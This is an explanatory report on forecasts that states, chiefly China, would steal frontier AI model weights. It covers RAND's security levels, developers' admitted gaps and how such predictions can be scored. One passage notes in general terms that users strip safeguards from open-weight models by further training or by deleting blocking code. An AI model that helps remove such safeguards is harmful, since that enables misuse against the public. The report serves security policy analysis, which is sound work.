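# Predictions that states would steal frontier AI model weights, and the record so far

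## Model weights, the ways to take them, and how a prediction of theft can be scored

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Since the early 2020s, security researchers, forecasters and former employees of AI companies have predicted that a state, usually China, would steal the weights of a leading American model and so obtain what its developer had taken years to build. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. There have been break-ins at AI developers, a criminal case over chip secrets and accusations that Chinese firms copied American models by other means. How far these events bear out a prediction depends on exactly what it predicted,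 because "stealing AI" can mean several different things.

### What a weight file holds

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and they start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the computer measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode whatever the model can do. Finding them accounts for nearly all the expense, and storing them takes only disk space.

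The size of a weight file depends on the number of weights (the parameter count) and the number of bits used to store each one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of openly published models, reports that the largest has 375 billion parameters and a weight file of 758 gigabytes, or about two bytes per parameter. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has more than seven times as many parameters (2.8 trillion), but its weight file is only about twice as large. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes when the weights were released in July 2026. The file is relatively small because K3 uses a four-bit number format, which NVIDIA lists in its description of the model. Four bits per parameter make 1.4 terabytes, and scaling factors and some parts kept at higher precision account for the rest.

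Developers of closed models do not publish such figures. The American research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, assumed that frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the best of their time, reach terabytes in size. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, used a figure of 2 terabytes. Moving that much data out of a guarded network in an afternoon would be hard, but an intruder with two months would need to send only about 3 megabits per second, less than a high-definition video stream.

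RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief would avoid the training cost and pay only to run the model. RAND thought that, besides the weights, the thief would need only computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit). It thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

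Computing power is still a constraint. K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them can hold the model. Such a server is within reach of a mid-sized company, let alone a state. Serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies as research assistants, takes data centers, which a thief would have to get separately.

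Once the thief has the chips, they can run the model without the developer's monitoring and remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe how users of openly published models already remove safeguards, either by training the model a little more on harmful examples or by deleting the code that blocks harmful uses. Further training can also make a model more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was trained from K3's weights, scored 3.5 points higher than K3 at the same size on the Japanese financial exams in *JFinBench* (2026). To get a similar gain, a thief would need the data and skilled staff.

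The weight file does not contain the training data, the training code or the next model, and it loses value over time. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best openly published ones on prominent benchmarks, so a stolen model might put its new owner some months ahead of anyone using a published one.

### Five things that get called stealing AI

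Weight theft means copying a closed model's weights without permission. A model is closed when outsiders can reach it only through a website or a programming interface. They can submit inputs and receive outputs but, according to the US government agency NTIA, "cannot directly access the weights themselves". RAND counted 38 attack methods that could help someone gain access to the weights, ranging from guessing passwords and exploiting unpatched software to bribery, planting job candidates and an armed break-in.

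Stealing algorithmic secrets is different from stealing weights. These secrets are unpublished methods for building and training models, such as a better architecture or a way of cleaning data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that such a secret can be passed on in a short conversation. Experts at the report's workshop thought an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind most current models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Dean compared one kilobyte of secrets with two terabytes of weights and called the difference "around a million times", though by those figures the weights are two billion times larger.

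A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but a stolen method is valuable only to a thief or buyer with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. For such an actor, the method may well be worth more than the weights because it also improves every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They also note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

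Designs for chips and data centers describe the machines used to train and run models. They include neither a model nor the method for training one, and a thief would still have to manufacture the hardware. The United States prosecuted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing secrets of this type.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to give it some of the other's abilities. RAND included this among its 38 methods because its study covered "mimicry" of weights along with theft. But distillation does not copy the original weights, and the imitator ends up with different ones. If a Chinese firm distills an American chatbot, that does not fulfill a prediction that China would steal a weight file.

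Finally, people can lawfully use open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. (Many withhold the training data and code, so "open source" is usually the wrong name.) The licence may set conditions. Willison quotes the licence of K2, K3's predecessor, which required businesses with more than $20 million in monthly revenue from a product to display the model's name in it. Ignoring that clause would only breach the licence.

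Open-weight models, rather than theft, could explain almost any sudden jump in a country's AI capability. One such model, K3, was close to the frontier when it was released. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one benchmark of professional tasks and second only to Claude Fable 5 on another. Anyone who downloaded K3 got that capability without stealing anything.

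### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Many of the predictions use terms from RAND's 2024 report, which sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defences into five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each security level is meant to counter the attacker class of the same number.

| Class and level | Typical attacker | Budget for the operation | Staff | Time | What the matching defence achieves |
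|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 | 1 | days | likely stops them |
| OC2 / SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | up to $10,000 | 1 | weeks | likely stops most |
| OC3 / SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | up to $1 million | 10 | months | likely stops them |
| OC4 / SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, standard operation | up to $10 million | 100 | a year | likely stops most |
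| OC5 / SL5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | up to $1 billion | 1,000 | years | could plausibly stop most |

The figures are rough ceilings. Insiders fit the scale badly because a disgruntled researcher has hardly any budget but may already have access to the weights. RAND placed insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes a comparable effort. A state can also work at several levels, since the same intelligence service may run dozens of OC4 operations in a year and save its OC5 effort for a handful of targets. Whether weights are "secure against China" therefore depends on how high a priority China gives to stealing them.

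RAND's wording ("likely", "plausibly") leaves room for argument over whether a developer has reached a level. Dean gives a more precise definition for weights, under which a developer reaches a level if it has a 95 percent chance of withstanding an attacker of the matching class who tries to steal frontier weights in under two months. A developer at a high level could still lose its weights to repeated attempts, and RAND gives the same warning in general terms about its own estimates of what attackers can do. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and a state makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because both defender and attacker learn from failed ones.

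### Four claims that a prediction may make

A warning about weight theft can contain up to four claims:

- The weights could be stolen: the defences would not stop a given class of attacker.
- A state tried to steal them.
- The state succeeded and holds a usable copy.
- Capability spread as a result: the thief, or someone supplied by the thief, could do things with AI that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

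An invented case shows how much these can differ. Suppose that in March 2027 an American developer announces a break-in. Intruders spent six weeks in its network and reached a server that held the weights of its best model. The US government attributes the operation to a Chinese intelligence service and publishes convincing evidence. The developer's logs show 40 gigabytes of unexplained outgoing traffic, far less than the 1.5 terabytes of the weight file.

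This confirms that a state tried, but not whether it succeeded. The 40 gigabytes is less than 3 percent of the file, but intruders with six weeks may have altered the logs or found another way to get the data out. It is also unclear whether the weights could have been stolen. A limit on outgoing traffic may have stopped the intruders, or they may have come for something else and would have met no obstacle had they tried to take the weights. Now suppose that in September a Chinese company releases a model as good as the American one. The company may have used stolen weights, trained the model itself, distilled it or built it on open weights. Newspapers would connect the release to the break-in, but the break-in would not show which of these happened.

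If the logs had recorded the whole file leaving, and the developer had traced a working copy to the Chinese service, the first three claims would hold. The fourth would still need separate evidence. Bengio and colleagues mention research into "inferring model heritage", which means working out whether one model descends from another. Such methods might help if the thief released something, but they are no use if an intelligence service runs the stolen model in secret.

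A forecaster's probabilities for these claims must also be consistent with one another. If a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of a serious attempt by 2030, a 30 percent chance that such an attempt succeeds, and a 50 percent chance that a successful theft spreads the capability, the implied chance is 24 percent for a theft and 12 percent for a theft that spreads the capability. A reader who remembers only the 80 percent will think the forecaster considered both outcomes much more likely than that.

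A theft is state-directed if a government ordered it or knowingly supported it, whatever the thief's nationality. An employee who copies files to found a company in Shanghai may not be acting for the Chinese government.

### What makes a prediction scorable, and the four verdicts

To be scored, a prediction needs a date, a named outcome and a way to observe that outcome. Dean reports a poll of security professionals on whether a state actor would steal a frontier US model before 2030. The question has a date and an outcome, which is more than most warnings offer, but the outcome is ambiguous. A long training run produces many versions of a model. The developers of K2-Horizon, for example, published 380 intermediate checkpoints for six models, plus 23 compressed builds. It is unclear whether stealing a half-trained checkpoint or last year's flagship would count. RAND noted in 2024 that a leading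 model had already leaked irretrievably once, and perhaps twice. Its sources concern Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Neither leak was a state's theft of closed weights, but both could count as fulfilling a carelessly worded prediction.

Observation is the hardest of the three requirements. A theft may go unnoticed, and a developer or government that does notice may keep quiet. A theft counts as observed only if someone has detected it and made it public, with credible attribution. According to RAND, many national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. "China will steal the weights by 2027" is therefore a different prediction from "by 2027 it will be publicly known that China has stolen the weights", and if nothing comes to light, only the second is clearly wrong.

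Four verdicts follow from this, and a prediction with several parts may earn a different one for each part.

A prediction is *borne out* when credible public evidence shows that the predicted outcome has occurred by the date. The evidence has to match the claim, so proof of an attempted theft does not bear out a prediction that a theft would succeed.

A forecast is scored *not borne out* when its date has passed, the outcome has not appeared, and the outcome would very probably have been visible had it occurred. This score can apply to forecasts of a public scandal or an announced government response, but usually not to forecasts of a secret theft.

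A prediction is *not yet due* if its deadline has not passed and the predicted outcome has not been observed. The verdict can change to "borne out" at any time, but it can change to "not borne out" before the deadline only if the outcome becomes impossible.

*Cannot be judged* covers predictions with no date or no definite outcome, and those whose date has passed but whose outcome could easily have happened unseen. A forecaster can get this verdict by staying vague, but some of the most careful forecasts get it too, because they concern an act that a competent spy service would hide.

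## RAND's 2024 warning about weight security, and where developers stand now

The findings in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024, support the conditional prediction that if a highly capable state made stealing a frontier model's weights a priority, the defences of the time would not reliably stop it. The report does not forecast that a state would steal weights, and it gives no date or probability. It also says that adequate security would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be", which implies that developers would still be exposed years later unless they changed course.

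### Earlier warnings

The concern was at least two years old by then. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team recalls writing a forum post with the researcher Lennart Heim in 2022 about big problems that information security might help solve, including how to protect AI companies from the attention of states. The speaker still thought this problem could be solved, but only with a lot of work.

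RAND issued an interim version of its study in 2023. That September, Anthropic (2023) released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, and OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December. Both companies promised to strengthen their safeguards as their models became more capable. RAND welcomed the principle but found that such frameworks did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. It designed its five security levels partly to fill that gap.

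### How RAND reached its judgments

Sella Nevo led a team of six authors, five from RAND and one from the security firm Pattern Labs, who interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and another four had worked at such companies. The rest were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. Because more than half of the interviewees worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, the report is hard to dismiss as outsiders' alarm. But the six government specialists, who were the most likely to know at first hand what intelligence services can do, made up less than a fifth of the panel.

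The team then listed the attack vectors, the ways an attacker might get closer to the weights. It normally included a vector only if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system. It made exceptions for some AI-specific vectors that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, and for a few advanced ones that several experts vouched for without public evidence. The final list has 38 vectors in nine categories.

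| Category | Vectors | What it covers | Expert views on feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Making a system carry out an intruder's commands | Fairly close |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Misusing genuine accounts | Fairly close |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Weaknesses in the system that decides who may enter | Fairly close |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Less protected copies or entrances | Fairly close |
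| AI-specific vectors | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, and imitation of a model through its outputs | Agreement that nobody could be sure |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Isolated networks and intercepted signals | Very varied |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Anything from trespassing to a military takeover | Very varied |
| Supply chain | 3 | Suppliers of equipment, code and services | Very varied |
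| Human intelligence | 5 | People whom an attacker recruits, coerces or plants | Very varied |

For each attack vector, the team scored how feasible it was for each of the five attacker classes, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Experts gave their own estimates, commented on draft scores over several rounds, and then debated them at workshops. The published scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors.

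Each score is an estimate of how likely a single operation is to complete that one step against an average technology company with basic (SL1) protection. State hackers who score a 5 on one step could still fail to steal a frontier developer's weights, because they might need to complete several such steps in a row and the developer ought to have better defences than an average company.

Eight of the vectors were probably infeasible for amateurs, criminals and industrial spies (OC1 to OC3) but feasible for states (OC4 or OC5). A company that had prepared only for criminals might not have considered them. The experts agreed much less about states than about the weaker attackers, so RAND's evidence is weakest where it matters most for predicting state theft.

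### Why a determined state is hard to keep out

Nevo and the other authors gave several reasons to expect a determined state to get through. One is that states reuse their tools. Analysts often judge a system's security by what it would cost to break into it, say $500,000 to buy or develop a way into a popular web browser. A state that has already paid for that tool can use it on the next target for far less. To illustrate the scale of such investment, RAND noted that US spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011 and that the Defense Department set aside at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020. For China, it cited testimony by the FBI director that implied a workforce of more than 175,000 hackers. An operation in RAND's highest class, with 1,000 staff, would occupy less than 1 percent of them.

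States also know of weaknesses that defenders do not. RAND assumed that leading states have access to large numbers of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker has not yet found or fixed. It also described cases in which states developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. A developer cannot prepare a specific defence against an unknown method. It can only add independent layers of security, so that an intruder who defeats one still faces the others. RAND's benchmarks call for two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer had an even chance of failing, two would both fail a quarter of the time and eight would all fail about once in 250 attempts. These odds hold only if the layers are independent, and a well-placed insider may be able to get past several at once.

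The variety of routes also favours the attacker, because spending on better software does not protect against a bribed employee or a tampered machine. RAND pointed out that American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft had all suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

RAND proposed SL5 in response, but wrote that nobody could achieve it at the time. Except when the model was serving users, its weights would stay on a network with no outside connection, and even approved staff would be unable to take large amounts of data out of the room. Nobody would have unsupervised access. The developer would make its own hardware and software or buy them only from extremely reliable suppliers, and it would leave a critical system broken rather than connect an outside device to repair it. Some equipment had yet to be developed. RAND recommended work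 on a device for holding models, similar to a hardware security module, which is tamper-resistant and uses a secret key without revealing it. RAND thought that some measures might take years, without saying how many, and that SL5 as a whole would probably require help from the national security community.

### Whether any file in daily use can be state-proof

A sceptic might reply that if spies can take secrets from intelligence agencies, perhaps no organisation can protect a file that it uses all day from a government determined to steal it. The claim that a state could steal the weights would then be true of almost any valuable file, not just AI weights. Some of RAND's experts went nearly this far, saying that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. Others thought that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker.

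Model weights are hard to isolate because, to serve customers, a developer has to load copies onto machines that answer requests from the internet. Even SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels, makes an exception to full isolation for this purpose, and RAND said that serving a model at that level would need more research.

But weights are easier to protect than most secrets in one respect, because hardly anyone needs to read them. An engineer has to read a chip design to work with it, but users and most staff need only a model's outputs, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that returns answers and little else. The size of the file also helps. If hardware limited a server's output to 10,000 tokens of text per second, or about 40 kilobytes, a file as large as Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about 15 months to leave. If a hundred such servers leaked at once, it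 would take less than five days. RAND's experts had a heated debate about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

The experts overwhelmingly agreed that the natural next step was confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or sealed off even while a chip is working on it. However, it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

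The reply is a good argument against demanding perfect security, but RAND never promised perfect security, even at SL5. A developer can make theft slower, more expensive and more likely to fail, so that it takes a top-priority operation instead of a routine one.

### What Anthropic concedes about its own defences

Anthropic has revised its scaling policy many times since 2023, and its policy page says version 3.4 takes effect in July 2026. In August it published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of its models and safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, summarises the appendix on weight security. The company's current standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), aims to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain several new zero-days. Anthropic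 added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of protecting against them.

This is strong evidence about Anthropic, since a company has little to gain from telling customers that a foreign government could get past its defences. It is weaker evidence about competitors, whose systems Anthropic cannot inspect. ASL-3 also excludes sophisticated insiders, while RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so a developer could satisfy ASL-3 and still fall somewhat short of SL3.

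According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights. Three closely match RAND's benchmarks: hardware security keys at SL2, and approval by more than one person and automated detection of unusual activity at SL3. Two others, limits on outgoing bandwidth and lists of permitted programs, resemble SL4 measures, although RAND wants hardware to enforce the bandwidth limits. A few SL4 measures do not put a developer at SL4, which also requires everything from the lower levels. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten controls without saying which, so outsiders cannot tell how completely the controls apply.

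Anthropic expects the problem to get harder for three reasons. It is adding computing power from several providers, some with less mature security than others, which gives attackers more places to try. It also thinks AI capabilities are improving faster than defences, which benefits sophisticated attackers. Finally, as ai.rud.is explains, theft becomes more attractive as developers check their customers more carefully and make their models harder to distill, because it becomes more expensive to get the same capabilities in other ways.

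### The Financial Times report of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The rating applies to the companies and not to individual models, so one model may be better protected than another (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*).

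Many outlets repeated the story within a day or two, but their coverage adds little independent support. Reuters said it could not verify the report. However, the rating agrees with an earlier estimate in the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which described frontier AI companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3.

The newspaper also quoted two former officials by name. Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security practices, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and far from the security they would need against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between the risks the companies describe and what they spend on security. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes her as saying the companies "should frankly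 be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been described. Faisal reports that the company said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because outsiders can study published policies and talk to people, but they cannot see how a company has configured its servers or whether employees follow the rules. They may miss weaknesses as easily as strengths. The objection is much weaker against the broader conclusion, since Anthropic itself had written in August that its protections did not extend to the most sophisticated state attackers.

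A better objection is that these judgments are not independent of the original warning. If Anthropic is right about who carried out the assessments, RAND devised the scale, issued the warning and graded the companies. RAND's 2024 report also thanks Neuberger among the experts who contributed to its ideas. The ratings may still be right, but their agreement with the 2024 report is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had reached the same view by different methods. Anthropic's own admission is the most valuable evidence because it does not depend on RAND's grading.

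For OpenAI there is no comparable admission here, only the two unnamed sources and Rosen's judgment.

### What stronger security costs

Developers could have better security today if they were willing to work more slowly. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that they would need to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict what employees can access. Mehta notes that such measures could slow the development of new models. Researchers routinely run, modify and retrain large models, and every additional approval or isolated machine delays that work.

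A hypothetical example shows how security can slow research. A team with 240 working days a year can run 120 experiments on a full-sized model if each takes two days. If security procedures add a day to each experiment, it can run only 80. A company with rivals only months behind would feel the loss of a third of its experiments, even if it considered the security worthwhile.

RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most disrupt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer limited access to a few dozen people at most. Others considered such a limit unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND thought that better interfaces could ease the conflict by letting more people use the weights without being able to copy them.

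Competition makes the problem worse. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, while much of the benefit goes to the country or the public. This is the best argument for Neuberger's view that the government should require more, since a rule that applied to every American developer would not put the careful ones at a disadvantage to the rest, though it would still slow them all relative to foreign competitors. Rosen wanted the government to help as well, by giving companies classified threat assessments and specialised expertise.

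### How the warning has held up

RAND implied that developers would remain exposed unless they changed course. Anthropic's own account shows that this has been true of Anthropic, and it is probably true of OpenAI too, though the public evidence is weaker. Reaching SL5 by now would have been surprising for either company, because RAND expected some of the necessary measures to take years. Neither has fully reached SL4 either, which is more significant because that level is meant for routine state operations, and leading groups can mount more than a hundred of those a year.

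These ratings do not show whether a determined state would succeed. A security level is partly a checklist, and RAND acknowledged that a company might achieve similar protection by other means. Staged attempts to extract the weights, which RAND includes in its SL4 benchmark, would be a more direct test. The experts who thought SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker would find a rating close to SL3 fairly reassuring. Anthropic, which knows its defences far better than those experts did, has not claimed that its defences are sufficient.

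Even if China could take the weights, it may not have done so, because it would also have to want them enough to take skilled people off military or diplomatic targets. If a stolen model would put China only some months ahead of what Moonshot and other Chinese companies publish, its intelligence services might reasonably have had other priorities.

However, AI companies may be becoming more valuable targets. In the week of the *Financial Times* report, according to Faisal, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A foreign intelligence service would have good reason to want those discoveries, though it might get them more easily from a researcher's notes than from the weights of the model that made them.

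## Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 prediction of leaks to China within two years

In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted leaks to China within two years. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. It was released on June 4, 2024, according to *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), within weeks of RAND's report, which put no date on a theft. Aschenbrenner was a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) says he had written an internal memo criticising OpenAI's security before the company dismissed him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. He later turned the essay into the investment thesis of a hedge fund (Fortune, 2025).

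### What the chapter predicts

In the essay's security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner wrote that "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, and gave a window of 12 to 24 months. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, printed the same forecast on June 23, 2024, so the wording has not been changed since. The window ran from June 2025 to June 2026.

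He used "breakthroughs" to mean algorithmic secrets. He did not predict that China would steal model weights by mid-2026, and he thought stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China. His forecast about weights was that developers were not on track to protect them even from North Korea by the time they built AGI, which he considered a real possibility in three to four years, around 2027 or 2028.

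The chapter also contains a softer forecast that America "may well" supply China with the breakthroughs if security does not improve. That forecast would not be wrong if developers improved their security and no leak followed. The firm version has no condition or probability, and Aschenbrenner repeats it near the end of the chapter, so it is fair to hold him to it.

### The argument, and how well each part stands up

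Aschenbrenner first argued that the secrets were valuable. He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, so three years of progress would be worth as much as a cluster about 30 times larger. He guessed that US export controls on Nvidia chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold, so a leak of one year's methods would cancel the controls' effect. He also thought that developers were running out of text to train on and were just then inventing a way around this "data wall", using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and synthetic data.

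The rate is reasonable, since the estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a halving every eight months, comes to a factor of 2.8 a year. But that estimate covers models from 2012 to 2023, and developers published their methods for most of that period. It therefore measures all progress, while a thief gains only what it could not have read in a paper or worked out itself. At that rate, secrets are worth a tenfold increase in computing power only if the thief would otherwise have needed about 27 months to catch up. Aschenbrenner did expect American labs to be years ahead. But Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, which makes so long a lead in methods doubtful unless leaks or distillation had already shortened it.

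His description of lab security has held up best. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets with hardly any background checks, that they kept material on easily hacked online services and discussed work at San Francisco parties, and that passers-by could read screens through office windows. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any lab, placed itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted in 2025 considered several routes to such secrets feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They worried most about people, including staff who reveal information in casual conversation. IAPS's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* also rates the industry's security as "likely insufficient" against advanced attackers. Some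 of the evidence on security in *Situational Awareness* is hearsay. For instance, Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that the Chinese company ByteDance emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.

Aschenbrenner illustrated what intelligence agencies can do with past hacks and thefts by states and lesser attackers, such as breaking into any chosen iPhone with only its phone number and taking 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. He also cited the recent arrest of Linwei Ding at Google, which he called probably the tip of the iceberg. These examples show ability rather than motive, and he conceded that China's leaders probably did not yet take AGI seriously enough to make their most extreme efforts. His forecast about secrets did not depend on such efforts, because he thought ordinary industrial espionage would be enough to get them.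 The concession matters more for weights, because a security expert told him that China would probably get AGI weights even after a private crash programme to protect them, but only if it made them its top priority.

This difference helps explain why he ranked secrets above weights in the near term. The weights for AGI did not exist yet, but the methods for building it were already being developed and were in researchers' heads and on their laptops. He expected weights to matter more than secrets once AI could do AI research by itself. He worried most that China would steal the weights of an automated researcher at that point and use copies of it to erase the American lead.

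The ranking is sensible, but it gave him a forecast that is much harder to check than one about weights would have been.

### Claims that China was already inside

Three months before the essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made a stronger claim, which Aschenbrenner quotes at length. Andreessen called American AI labs the "security equivalent of swiss cheese" and said he assumed China had fully penetrated all of them and was downloading all their research and code every night.

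Andreessen described bribing cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops as a way in, but he cited no incident. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that he made the remarks in a dispute with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor who had defended the company for publishing less of its research. Andreessen concluded that the government must nationalise OpenAI, then explained that he did not want this and had meant to show that closed development was foolish. Elon Musk joined in to say that a state could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property.

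Because Andreessen said "all", a convincing forensic audit showing that even one lab had no intruder would have refuted him. No lab has published such an audit, and a sceptic could reply that the auditors had missed something. By August 2025, War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) was using the phrase as a plain description of the leading labs, although the evidence had never justified treating it as fact.

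Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government, consulted more than 200 people over thirteen months for its first report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), which the State Department commissioned. The executive summary warns only that advanced systems "could be stolen". But in a passage quoted in TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, the full report says that attempts to steal models would probably succeed unless the government directly supported the labs, "if they have not already". That June, Edouard Harris told The Washington Times (2024) that what America was developing was "just being stolen on a routine basis". The State Department told the newspaper that Gladstone's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views.

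The 2025 report, by Edouard Harris and his brother Jeremie, makes the boldest claims. They wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab, and that insiders had told them during their 2022–2024 investigation that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Aschenbrenner never claimed that states had repeatedly stolen weights.

Harris and Harris drew on more than 100 interviews. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach the weights of the company's most valuable model and remove them undetected. The researcher said staff had reported both flaws, but the company left them open for months. If so, someone could have stolen the weights, but this isn't evidence that anyone did. Harris and Harris guess that China had probably heard about the flaws, since the news had reached them. A former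 senior intelligence official also told them of non-public cases in which China had acquired unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students. The official's account is the closest either report comes to direct evidence of leaked ideas, but it includes no date, document or name.

Other evidence is weaker. A researcher reported a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all of it. Harris and Harris advise readers to "assume" that China knows every algorithmic secret in American labs and has passed them on to its leading companies, but they acknowledge in a footnote that they have no specific information about which companies received the secrets.

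The anonymity is reasonable, since lab employees feared losing influence and intelligence officials cannot publish their files. But outsiders cannot tell how many insiders spoke of stolen weights, or whether any had seen evidence themselves rather than hearing about it from a colleague. The sample also leans towards people who were alarmed, because those who thought security was adequate had less reason to come forward. Jeremie Harris told TIME that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers worried about where their employers were heading.

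A theft of weights would leave evidence, such as server logs, an unauthorized copy or an indictment, but it is hard to think of any evidence that could refute the advice to assume that China knows everything.

### Whether the ideas would have spread anyway

Some doubters accept that ideas leak but deny that it matters much, because China would soon have had them anyway. Andreessen's business partner, Horowitz, applies a version of this argument to hiring. According to a summary of Horowitz (2026), in *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future*, Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that secrecy "was always a delusion". This is poor evidence of leaks, since a researcher's nationality does not show that they have passed on a secret. A better argument is that researchers change employers, and sometimes countries, and take what they know with them.

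Aschenbrenner answered that some industries do keep secrets that can be explained quickly. Employees of quantitative trading firms had told him that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to destroy their firm's advantage, yet these firms stay ahead. He thought that only dozens of people at a lab needed the details of a given breakthrough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are less hopeful. They point out that a lab often has to share a technique widely among its engineers to use it, and they doubt that a lab can isolate its ideas completely.

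He also cited a historical case. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld his measurements showing that graphite might work in a reactor. The next year a German physicist measured graphite incorrectly and had no published figure to check against, so the German bomb project pursued heavy water instead, which proved a dead end. Secrecy can evidently matter even when a rival has excellent scientists. But it worked here because the Germans made a mistake nobody could have planned on, and the later American bomb project did lose secrets to Soviet spies.

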